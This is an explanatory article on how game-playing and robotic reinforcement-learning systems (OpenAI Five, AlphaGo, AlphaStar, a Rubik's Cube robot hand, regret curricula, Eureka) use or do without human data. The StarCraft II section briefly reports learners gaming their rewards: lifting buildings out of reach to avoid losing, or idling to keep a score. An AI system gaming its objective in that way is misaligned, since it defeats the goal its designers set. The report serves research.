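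An earlier experiment with the one-against-one version of the game gave a similar result. OpenAI found that with rewards only for winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and partly levelled off. The resulting bot reached semi-professional level, with a rating of 70 compared with 90 for the best version trained with shaped rewards. The developers had also rewarded the one-against-one bot for creep blocking, which means standing in front of one's own creeps to slow them down, but this reward turned out to be unnecessary. A two-against-two version that one developer left training over a holiday learned the technique without it.

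The project also required a lot of human work beyond the reward table. Over ten months, the developers changed the network, the rules or the available information more than twenty times, carrying the trained network over each time. They then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used about a fifth of the original's computing power and won over 98% of its games against it. The original had done most of its training while its design was still changing, and Rerun benefited from what the developers had learned in the process.

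### Opponents that improve at the same pace

OpenAI Five learned through *self-play*, in which a system trains against copies of itself. This provides an automatic curriculum. A beginner faces another beginner and can win by playing slightly better. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, so nobody has to decide how hard the next opponent should be. According to OpenAI, the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, gathered gold and fought over lanes after several hours, and followed basic human strategies after several days. All five heroes began attacking together later still.

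A policy that only ever plays its latest version can forget how to beat other styles. In 20% of games, OpenAI Five therefore played an older version of itself. The system chose these opponents as follows:

1. Every ten training rounds, it added the current version to a pool and gave it a score equal to the highest in the pool.
2. It picked opponents at random, with probabilities proportional to e^q, where q is an opponent's score.
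3. When the current version beat an old one, the old one's score fell by 0.01/(Np), where N is the size of the pool and p is the probability of picking that opponent. When the old version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by p corrects for some opponents playing more often than others. On average, each opponent's score falls in proportion to how often the current version beats that opponent. Versions that it always beats soon drop out of use, leaving those that sometimes win.

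Training an agent against copies of itself removes the need to arrange opponents from easy to hard, but the copies may never try what a human opponent would. The first one-against-one agent, in 2017, beat scripted bots but struggled against people. It began to beat them after the developers randomised the heroes' health, speed and other properties in training. When a human tester later found a way to win consistently, the developers increased the randomisation and the tester started losing.

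### How people beat it

At a tournament in August 2018, an earlier version of OpenAI Five lost to two teams of professionals. The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* noted that the AI's heroes often stayed together when they should have spread out, which the human players exploited.

The public matches in 2019 tested such weaknesses on a larger scale. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against OpenAI Five, and one of them won ten in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team avoided group fights and attacked buildings in another lane. Its players kept the bots' creeps out of their base, which made the buildings there much harder to destroy. They used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to strike and escape. They also bought items for damaging buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly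 once it was exposed, because the bots were slow to defend it.

Ten wins in a row against a system that loses 0.6% of its games can't be luck. The network did not learn during the event, so a plan that worked once could work again, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out. Self-play probably explains part of the weakness, since copies that favour group fights give each other little practice against a team that refuses to fight. Because the system only played itself, it also greatly underestimated how well its five-hero attacks would work against people, a developer said in the session that nadipity hosted.

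Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The statistics broadly support this. The first human win came after 459 games, and the 115 players who beat the system had an average rating of 6,500, far above the 95th percentile of roughly 5,000.

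## Go and StarCraft II: human games used and then removed

OpenAI Five had a detailed reward table, but DeepMind's programs for Go and StarCraft II were rewarded mainly on whether they won or lost, and took their knowledge from records of people playing. DeepMind also trained versions of both programs without human games. The Go version became stronger than its predecessors, but the StarCraft II version ended up weaker than the game's very easy built-in opponent.

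In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Chess programs had long relied on rules of thumb for judging positions, but nobody found rules that worked well for Go. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, programs had to learn how to judge Go positions from databases of games or, later, from self-play.

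### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how its training started from human demonstrations. The researchers trained a policy network for about three weeks to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. The network predicted the human's move correctly in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

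They then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day and about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, although the network did not look ahead. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

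The complete program did look ahead. It ran many simulations from the current position, each following one line of play. At every position along the way, a simulation took the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and two moves are still untried, one with a P of 0.4 and the other 0.001. The second term is 4c for the first move and 0.01c for the other, so the search will try the first much sooner. The policy network thus narrows 250 legal moves down to a few.

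The imitation network did this job better than the self-play network, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. But human games worked poorly for training the value network, which judges who is winning. It memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Training it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, reduced the error on new games to 0.234.

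### AlphaGo Zero: starting from random moves

A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The next year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. A single network gives both the move probabilities and a prediction of the winner, and it learns in a loop:

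1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. It records how the simulations were divided among the possible moves, and who won the game.
3. It trains the network to match both records.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity it minimises is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game, v is the predicted result, π is a move's share of the simulations and p is the probability that the network gave it. If the network gives a move 10% and the search then spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the target for that move becomes 50%. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network gets a useful correction at every move as well as a result at the end. Like Go-Explore, the program produces its own demonstrations.

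The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually preferred variations that were new to professionals. It learned ladders, a type of capturing sequence that people learn near the beginning, much later in training.

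### The other changes in AlphaGo Zero

Human games were not the only thing that changed between these programs:

| | Version that beat Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero (40 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handcrafted inputs and fast simulated games | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Two, older design | One, newer design | One, newer design |
| Learns its moves from the search | No | Yes | Yes |
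| Rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. To test the network designs separately, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. The newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added around 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points would mean winning 99.9% of games, so the better network could account for most of the 100–0 result by itself. The match is therefore weak evidence about the effect of human games.

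AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. However, it was initially trained on human games and also used handcrafted inputs and fast simulated games, and any of these three differences could have made it weaker.

There was also a more controlled experiment. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games and tested both on games between professionals:

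| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

Matching experts' moves is a different goal from winning. The self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but it was better at predicting who would win. It was also the stronger player, overtaking the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training.

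Silver and colleagues argue that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to copy it. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a stronger conclusion from the computer scientist Satinder Singh, that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The experiment supports this only for systems that do nothing but imitate humans. The human-trained network never went on to self-play, so the experiment doesn't test whether starting from human games lowers the level that reinforcement learning eventually reaches. Any such ceiling in Go was well above human level, since both the version that beat Lee and AlphaGo Master started from human games.

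### The knowledge that stayed

AlphaGo Zero still began with some knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list:

- It had the complete rules, including the legal moves and a way to score a finished game. The search could therefore work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead.
- Its input had the same grid structure as the board, which suits networks designed for images.
- It used the board's symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a position does not change who is winning, so each position provided eight training examples.

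They also tuned the search settings using a preliminary training run. But they removed a rule, used by all earlier programs, against filling in the protected spaces that keep a program's own stones alive.

Little of this is task knowledge, because it mostly describes the game rather than how to play it well. The perfect simulator is still a great advantage. AlphaGo Zero could try 1,600 continuations before every move without risking a wrong prediction, which a robot in a kitchen cannot do.

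AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, did not use the board's symmetries. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate networks for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It trained on twice as many positions, so the symmetries may have reduced the experience needed, though they were not essential. In chess, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions using features designed by experts. AlphaZero still had the rules of each game and a perfect simulator.

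### StarCraft II without human games

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players see only the areas near their own units. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained standard policy-gradient learners against the easiest built-in opponent. They tried three network designs, with 100 runs for each method and 600 million steps per run.

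None of the learners won a game. When the reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the most successful one learned to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of range. The opponent could not easily destroy them within the 30-minute limit, so the learner avoided constant losses.

They also tried a dense reward based on the game's score, which counts resources, units and buildings. Most learners trained on this reward let their first workers keep mining and built nothing more. The score is related to winning, but a learner that interferes with its workers loses income immediately, long before it can learn to use an army.

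Results from a simpler exercise suggest that random play is very unlikely to get anywhere. The player had to produce soldiers called marines, which requires first collecting resources and constructing two kinds of building. Even with the choice of actions limited to those needed, random play averaged less than one marine, compared with six for the best reinforcement learner and 138 for a novice human.

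### AlphaStar kept the human games

Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league in StarCraft II, and ranked above 99.8% of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways AlphaStar used human games.

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting policies already ranked above 84% of human players.

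Reinforcement learning then trained the agents to win, with a penalty when their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. The penalty used the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. This kept the agents from abandoning human strategies that they could not yet play well.

The last use of human games involved *build orders*, the sequences in which players construct buildings and units. The developers summarised each human game by the first 20 buildings and units constructed and a record of everything the player had at any point. During training, the main agents often received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for following it. An agent might therefore have to practise with flying units even while its ground army was winning more games. These shaping rewards came from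 human examples, but the developers had to know the game well enough to choose what the summaries should contain.

AlphaStar trained in a league of agents that included *exploiters*, which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. The league started only with agents trained to imitate human play (DeepMind, 2019). Many exploiters also returned to the imitation policy at intervals, so policies learned from human play kept re-entering the league throughout its 44 days of training.

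### Removing the human games from AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data by training simpler versions of the system:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

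For comparison, a bot that never acts rates 0, the very easy built-in bot rates 418 and the elite built-in bot rates 603. The version without human data was stronger than the bot that never acts but weaker than the very easy bot.

In the middle rows, reinforcement learning added 464 points to imitation when the penalty kept the policy close to human play, but only 84 points without it. A good starting policy was therefore not enough; training also had to preserve what the agents had copied while they learned to win.

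The gap between the first and last rows, 149 versus 1,540, is very large, but it may overstate how much AlphaStar needed human data. These experiments used one map and one pairing of races, and each lasted 10 billion steps. The full system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so 10 billion steps took it just over two days. A version without human data might have improved a good deal over the full 44 days of training. The developers had also chosen the network's design according to how well it imitated people, which could put a version trained without human data at a disadvantage.

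### Why Go could do without human games

The two games differ in several ways that affect learning:

| | Go | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at each decision | About 250 | About 10²⁶ |
| Length of a game | About 150 moves | Thousands of actions |
| Hidden information | None | Most of what the opponent is doing |
| Searching ahead | With a perfect simulator | Not used by AlphaStar |

An agent can learn a game from scratch even when the game has hidden information and can unfold in a vast number of ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego entirely through self-play. Stratego players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces, and its game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as Go's. Without searching ahead, DeepNash reached the all-time top three on an online platform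 with expert human players.

A more important difference is probably how much a learner can find out by playing badly. Every game of Go has a winner, even between two random players. Before AlphaGo, programs that judged positions by playing them out with simple policies had reached a weak amateur level, so even poor play gives some indication of which moves are good. In Stratego, players start with a complete army, and random moves soon lead to captures. In StarCraft II, players have to build their armies first. A random player would rarely destroy all of another random player's buildings, so most of their games would presumably end without a winner.

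The difficulty continues after a learner becomes competent. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few flying units and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. To discover that flying units can be better, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation. Human games give the learner complete examples of the strategy.

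Other kinds of help might replace human games. OpenAI Five learned a similarly complex game without imitating people, but it had a reward table and scripted purchases. In StarCraft II, deciding what to build is a large part of what the learner has to discover. A carefully designed reward might have replaced some of AlphaStar's human data, though the 2017 experiment shows that the game's own score was not good enough.

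Later StarCraft II projects also kept the imitation stage. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained a league of agents that began by imitating people and took strategies from recorded games. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) started from imitation with much less computing power, and reinforcement learning then significantly improved performance in all three experiments. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several other studies have focused on improving the league.

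### What the human games cost

Imitation on this scale requires many good examples. StarCraft II players had already recorded their games for other reasons, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to areas where many demonstrations exist.

Human data can also keep a learner close to human habits. AlphaStar's penalty lasted throughout training, so an agent that found a strong but unfamiliar strategy had to win enough extra games to offset it. Some evidence suggests that human habits persisted. AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it did not seem to use this ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data. The effect was welcome here because they wanted a fair contest with human players.

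It is harder to tell whether human data limited AlphaStar's strength. The final version was not clearly better than the best professionals, but its speed and view of the map were also restricted. In the ablations, the penalty made the agents much stronger. Phasing it out once an agent was already strong might have improved the agent further, but the ablations did not test this.

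## A robot hand: automatic curricula and machine-written rewards

AlphaStar could start from nearly a million recorded games, but nobody has a comparable record of a five-fingered robot hand turning a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained a policy for that task entirely in simulation and used an algorithm to set the curriculum. Training took several months and amounted to about 13,000 years of practice (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*).

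A simulator never matches a real hand exactly, and a policy that depends on the simulator's exact friction or timing will fail on the real one. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulation's physics and appearance from one episode to the next, so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions that its designers hope includes reality. But someone has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the robot, and if they are too wide, it struggles to learn. OpenAI's method, *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), sets the ranges during training.

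### Testing at the edge of the range

ADR works as follows:

1. Every parameter, such as the size of the cube, starts at a single value. For the physics, these values come from measurements of the real robot.
2. In about half of the episodes, the algorithm picks one parameter and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
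3. It counts how many goals the policy reaches in that episode, up to 50. A goal is either a quarter turn of the top face or a *flip*, which brings a different face to the top.
4. After 240 episodes at the same end of the same range, it takes the average. If the average is 20 or more, that end moves outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, the end moves back inwards.
5. In the remaining episodes, it draws every parameter at random from its range, and the policy simply trains.

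The simulated cube, for example, started at 5.7 cm across, and each step changed its size by about 0.3%. By the end of training, its size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, about 50 net steps in each direction. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

No single way of moving the fingers suits all of these conditions, but the policy network has a memory and can adjust during an attempt, although nobody programmed it to. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. Once the hand had handled a cube for a few seconds, Akkaya and colleagues could tell from the contents of the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. When they disabled a random finger joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

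### Comparisons with fixed ranges

Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with fixed ranges on an easier task, in which the hand turns a solid block to a series of target orientations. Each policy had ten attempts on the real hand, and the score was again the number of goals reached, up to 50.

| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
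| ADR, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had the same network, settings and computing power, but people had tuned the fixed ranges for an earlier version of the robot and simulator. A policy from that earlier project averaged 18.8 on the old equipment and only 4.0 on the new. The comparison therefore shows that ADR can save people from retuning the ranges whenever the hardware changes, but not that it beats well-tuned ranges for the same amount of training. The larger run did beat the old record.

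In a second experiment, Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final width. They trained new policies on fixed ranges, using the ranges that ADR had reached at four points in training. All of these policies learned more slowly than the one whose ranges grew, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. They tested this only in simulation, but the result is good evidence that widening the ranges gradually helped.

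### Success on the real cube

A full scramble takes 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, for a total of 43 goals. To save labour, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a scramble, which is as hard as undoing one. Each policy attempted the same sequence ten times.

| Policy | Average goals reached | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
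| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In all but the last row, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. The percentages are rough because there were so few attempts. The 20% comes from two attempts, and a third stopped one goal short. Two of the six attempts that got halfway reached exactly the 22 goals required. The sequence of 26 quarter turns was also unusually long, since almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer.

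### What people supplied

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the company's public announcement, states that ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge". That is true of the widths of the ranges, but people supplied a good deal else:

- **The parameters.** They decided what should vary, including friction, damping in the joints, delays, sensor noise, lighting and camera positions, and wrote a formula for how each one varies.
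- **The simulator.** They modelled the cube from 26 pieces with bevelled edges, and calibrated the simulated hand against the real one.
- **The reward.** The policy earned the reduction in its distance from the current goal, plus 5 for reaching the goal, and lost 20 for dropping the cube.
- **The solution.** A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the sequence of moves, and the policy learned only to carry them out.
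- **The hardware.** They modified the hand, built the sensors into the cube, and tracked the fingertips with a motion capture system.

The distance term in the reward is almost a potential-based shaping reward, since moving away from a goal subtracts as much reward as moving the same distance towards it adds. The only difference is that it omits the discount factor, which was 0.998.

Improving the simulator helped a great deal. On a simplified cube with two moving faces, a policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 face rotations on the real hand. After people improved the model of the fingers and recalibrated it, a new policy averaged 14.3. ADR can only vary effects that somebody has put into the simulator. The researchers added random disturbances from untrained neural networks to imitate some of the effects they had missed, and these worked better than opponents trained to make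 the policy fail.

### The dispute over "solving"

Many readers took the announcement's title to mean that the robot had worked out how to solve the cube. The Next Web quoted a *Washington Post* headline that said the hand had learned to solve it "on its Own – Just Like A Human".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the announcement misleading. According to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019), the main complaint was that an existing algorithm chose the moves. Marcus also objected to the low success rate, the modified equipment and the lack of tests on other objects. He called the work itself impressive, but suggested a title such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

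Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Wojciech Zaremba, its head of robotics, answered the points one by one and said that the hand also worked without sensors in the cube, though less well. When Marcus said that it had never completed a full scramble without them, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." The paper's results support Marcus on this point, since the hand completed none in ten attempts with cameras alone.

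OpenAI was open about the solver's role. Its announcement mentions Kociemba's algorithm in describing the method, and the paper says plainly that finding the moves was not the problem it addressed. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, also distinguish planning the rotations from carrying them out. The policy had learned to hold and turn the cube, but OpenAI's title made it easy to credit the policy with choosing the moves as well, which is usually hard for people but easy for a computer.

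### Choosing tasks by regret

ADR suits tasks that differ along numerical scales. It is harder to apply to mazes, where moving one wall can make a maze trivial or impossible. An automatic curriculum for such tasks needs another way to decide what the learner should practise. One option is *learning progress*, the recent change in the learner's performance on a task. Another is *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a task and the learner's own:

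regret = return of the best policy − return of the current policy

Suppose that reaching the goal of a maze earns 1, and that the learner can practise on three mazes:

| Maze | Learner's success | Best possible success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Several walls | 40% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Goal completely walled off | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A teacher that chose at random would give each maze a third of the practice. A teacher that chose the maze where the learner did worst would pick the impossible one every time. A teacher that maximises regret chooses the maze with several walls, and once the learner has mastered it, the regret falls and the teacher moves on.

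Regret has two drawbacks. Calculating it exactly requires the best policy for every maze, which is what training is supposed to find. And a solvable maze that is far too hard for the learner has a regret of 1, the highest possible, although the learner would gain nothing from practising on it.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gets around both problems by training a second learner. In its method, PAIRED, one network builds mazes by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles. Both learners then try each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the second learner's best return minus the first learner's average. The maze-builder and the second learner both train to increase this difference. If neither learner can solve a maze, the difference is zero, so the builder gains nothing from mazes that are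 impossible or much too hard. Because faster solutions earn more, the builder does best with the easiest maze that the second learner can solve and the first can't.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if training settles into an equilibrium, the first learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training several networks against each other may never reach one. They tested the learners on mazes designed by people, which none had trained on. In one, Labyrinth, learners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts. Learners trained against a builder that only tried to make them fail reached it in 10%, and those trained on random mazes never did. The gap was much smaller in simpler layouts.

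### Replaying and editing levels

Training a maze-builder is slow. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) instead generate levels at random and choose only which ones the learner should revisit. They score each level by the gap between the returns the learner predicted and the returns it got. This error is small on levels the learner has mastered, and also on levels it always fails, because it soon learns to predict failure. The error is largest on levels where the learner sometimes succeeds, which are the ones most worth practising.

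The method then ranks the levels and, in its simplest form, replays each in proportion to 1 divided by its rank. With three levels, the top one gets 55% of the replays, the second 27% and the third 18%. Scores go out of date as the learner improves, so the method also reserves a share of replays for levels it has not visited recently. The method significantly improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games, compared with choosing levels at random. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this scheme to choose its stored levels.

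*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that level replay adapts faster than PAIRED but lacks PAIRED's guarantee about worst-case regret, and modifies level replay to provide such a guarantee. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small edits to levels the learner has just replayed, such as moving an object, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. Simple levels can thus grow into complicated ones without a maze-building network, and training needs only one desktop graphics processor.

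### Comparisons with random choice

Later tests have been less favourable. *No Regrets* (2024) tried the leading methods on JaxNav, a simulated navigation task, and found that with several robots at once they did no better than random choice. To find out why, the researchers took 2,500 levels of the single-robot version, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and compared the methods' scores with the *learnability* of each level. If p is the learner's chance of success, learnability is

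p(1 − p)

In the three-maze example, learnability is about 0.05 for the open room, 0.24 for the maze with several walls and 0 for the impossible one. A maze that is solvable but still far too hard also gets 0. The methods' scores did not predict learnability. They depend on the learner's own estimates of how well it will do, and a robot that sees only a small part of its surroundings makes poor estimates.

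*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes a common score that compares the highest return so far on a level with the learner's value estimates. If the learner has never succeeded on a level, the highest return doesn't show what a better policy could achieve. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds that existing estimates do not identify the hardest levels. Its new estimate improved results with every method tested.

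*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) nevertheless concludes that regret-based curricula produce more robust policies, and the results on Labyrinth and Procgen support this. The benefit seems to depend on how well a method can estimate regret on a given task. Proofs about true regret do not guarantee that a curriculum based on a poor estimate will beat random choice, so the two need to be compared in each new application.

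### Rewards written by a language model

None of these methods writes the reward. People usually do that by trial and error, and *Eureka* (2023) hands the job to a language model, GPT-4. Its search works as follows:

1. People provide a description of the task, the source code of the simulated environment, and a function F that scores how well a trained policy does the task.
2. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer code.
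3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each candidate, and F scores the results.
4. The best candidate goes back into the prompt, together with a written summary of how its training went, and the model writes 16 more.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the reward function with the highest score.

A single candidate may not run, or it may run but work poorly. A batch of 16 is unlikely to fail completely. If half of all candidates failed to run, all 16 would fail in about one batch in 65,000.

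*Eureka* covers 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Part of the advantage probably comes from searching more. Each search tests 80 reward functions, whereas the participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each. The search also selects among its reward functions using the same score that decides the comparison with the experts. Each search needs 80 training runs, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

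The researchers also taught a simulated robot hand, of the same type OpenAI had used, to spin a pen between its fingers. The language model wrote the rewards, but people devised the two-stage curriculum. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the particular sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Policies that had only the first stage, or that trained on the spin from scratch, could not complete a single full cycle.

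### Curricula designed by a language model

More recent work also uses language models to help decide the order of training. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) reviews several approaches. Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined learning progress with a model's judgments of which tasks are interesting. Others, including Ryu and colleagues (2025) and Heravi and colleagues (2026), use models to break a difficult task into a series of easier ones.

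Pappalardo and colleagues begin with the limitations of choosing tasks by learning progress. Always practising the task on which the learner is improving fastest is the best strategy if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how fast the learner can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold, because a curriculum is useful mainly when one skill helps with another. Learning progress also can't distinguish between tasks on which the learner has never succeeded, since it is zero for all of them.

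Their method asks a language model about these effects before training starts. For each pair of tasks, the model estimates from 0 to 1 how much learning the first would help with the second. The curriculum then adds up the benefits along chains of tasks. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the link from gathering wood to making a pickaxe, and 0.8 to the link from making a pickaxe to mining iron. If every link also multiplies the benefit by 0.9, to give distant effects less weight, the value of gathering wood for the other two tasks is

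0.9 × 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.81 + 0.58 = 1.39

assuming that both matter equally. A task drops out of the sum once the learner has mastered it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the priority of a task is

learning progress × (its own importance + α × its value for other tasks)

where α sets how much the second part counts. The model also judges which unsolved tasks the learner is ready to attempt, based on what it can already do.

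They tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of survival and crafting. When the aim was to learn one goal, the method made substantial progress on some goals where learning progress alone made little or none. When the aim was to learn all 256, the gains were modest for a learner that could use only the game's basic actions. They were larger, and lasted to the end of training, for a learner that could use each skill it had already learned as a single step. This makes sense because such a learner benefits more from learning the earlier skills first.

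### Knowledge from human text

These methods reduce human labour, since nobody has to write the reward or put 256 goals in order, but they do not necessarily reduce the task knowledge that goes into the learner. In Pappalardo and colleagues' method, the language model makes all its judgments about how one goal helps with another before the learner acts. The information behind those judgments must therefore come from the descriptions people gave the model or from its training text, much of which people wrote. For example, people have explained many times that you need a pickaxe before you can mine iron, and the curriculum uses that knowledge even though nobody on the project wrote it down.

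In *Eureka*, the first candidate reward functions draw on the language model's training and on the environment's code, where a variable may well have a name like "distance to target". Later candidates also draw on the results of training runs, which provide information that may not be in any text. People still define success through the fitness function F, so a mistake in F would mislead the whole search.

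An ablation could help separate these sources by replacing the names of objects and goals with meaningless labels while keeping the rules of the game the same. A language model could then no longer rely on what people have written about wood and pickaxes, so any remaining advantage would have to come from its reasoning about the rules or from the results of training. ADR and regret-based curricula would give the same results with either set of names, because they use only the learner's measured performance. Measuring that performance requires practice, but it is possible even for tasks that nobody has written about.

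## Minecraft diamonds with and without human play

In Minecraft, a game of survival and building, finding diamonds deep underground takes a long series of steps, such as getting a pickaxe before mining iron. Researchers have trained programs to find diamonds using only recordings of human play, using recordings along with other training, and using no recordings.

The player starts with nothing in a newly generated world and works through these steps:

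1. Chop a tree for logs, and turn the logs into planks and sticks.
2. Make a crafting table from planks, and use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe, then make a stone pickaxe and a furnace.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelt it in the furnace and make an iron pickaxe.
5. Dig for diamonds with the iron pickaxe.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. The world is different every time, so a program cannot memorise a route. Even the first step, collecting a log, is very hard to do by chance. A player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 time steps in a row, and a learner that presses it at random half the time will manage that about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

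### Learning from online videos

Many people post videos of their Minecraft games, but a video does not record which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, recovered the missing actions and trained a policy on them:

1. Paid contractors played for 1,962 hours while software recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse.
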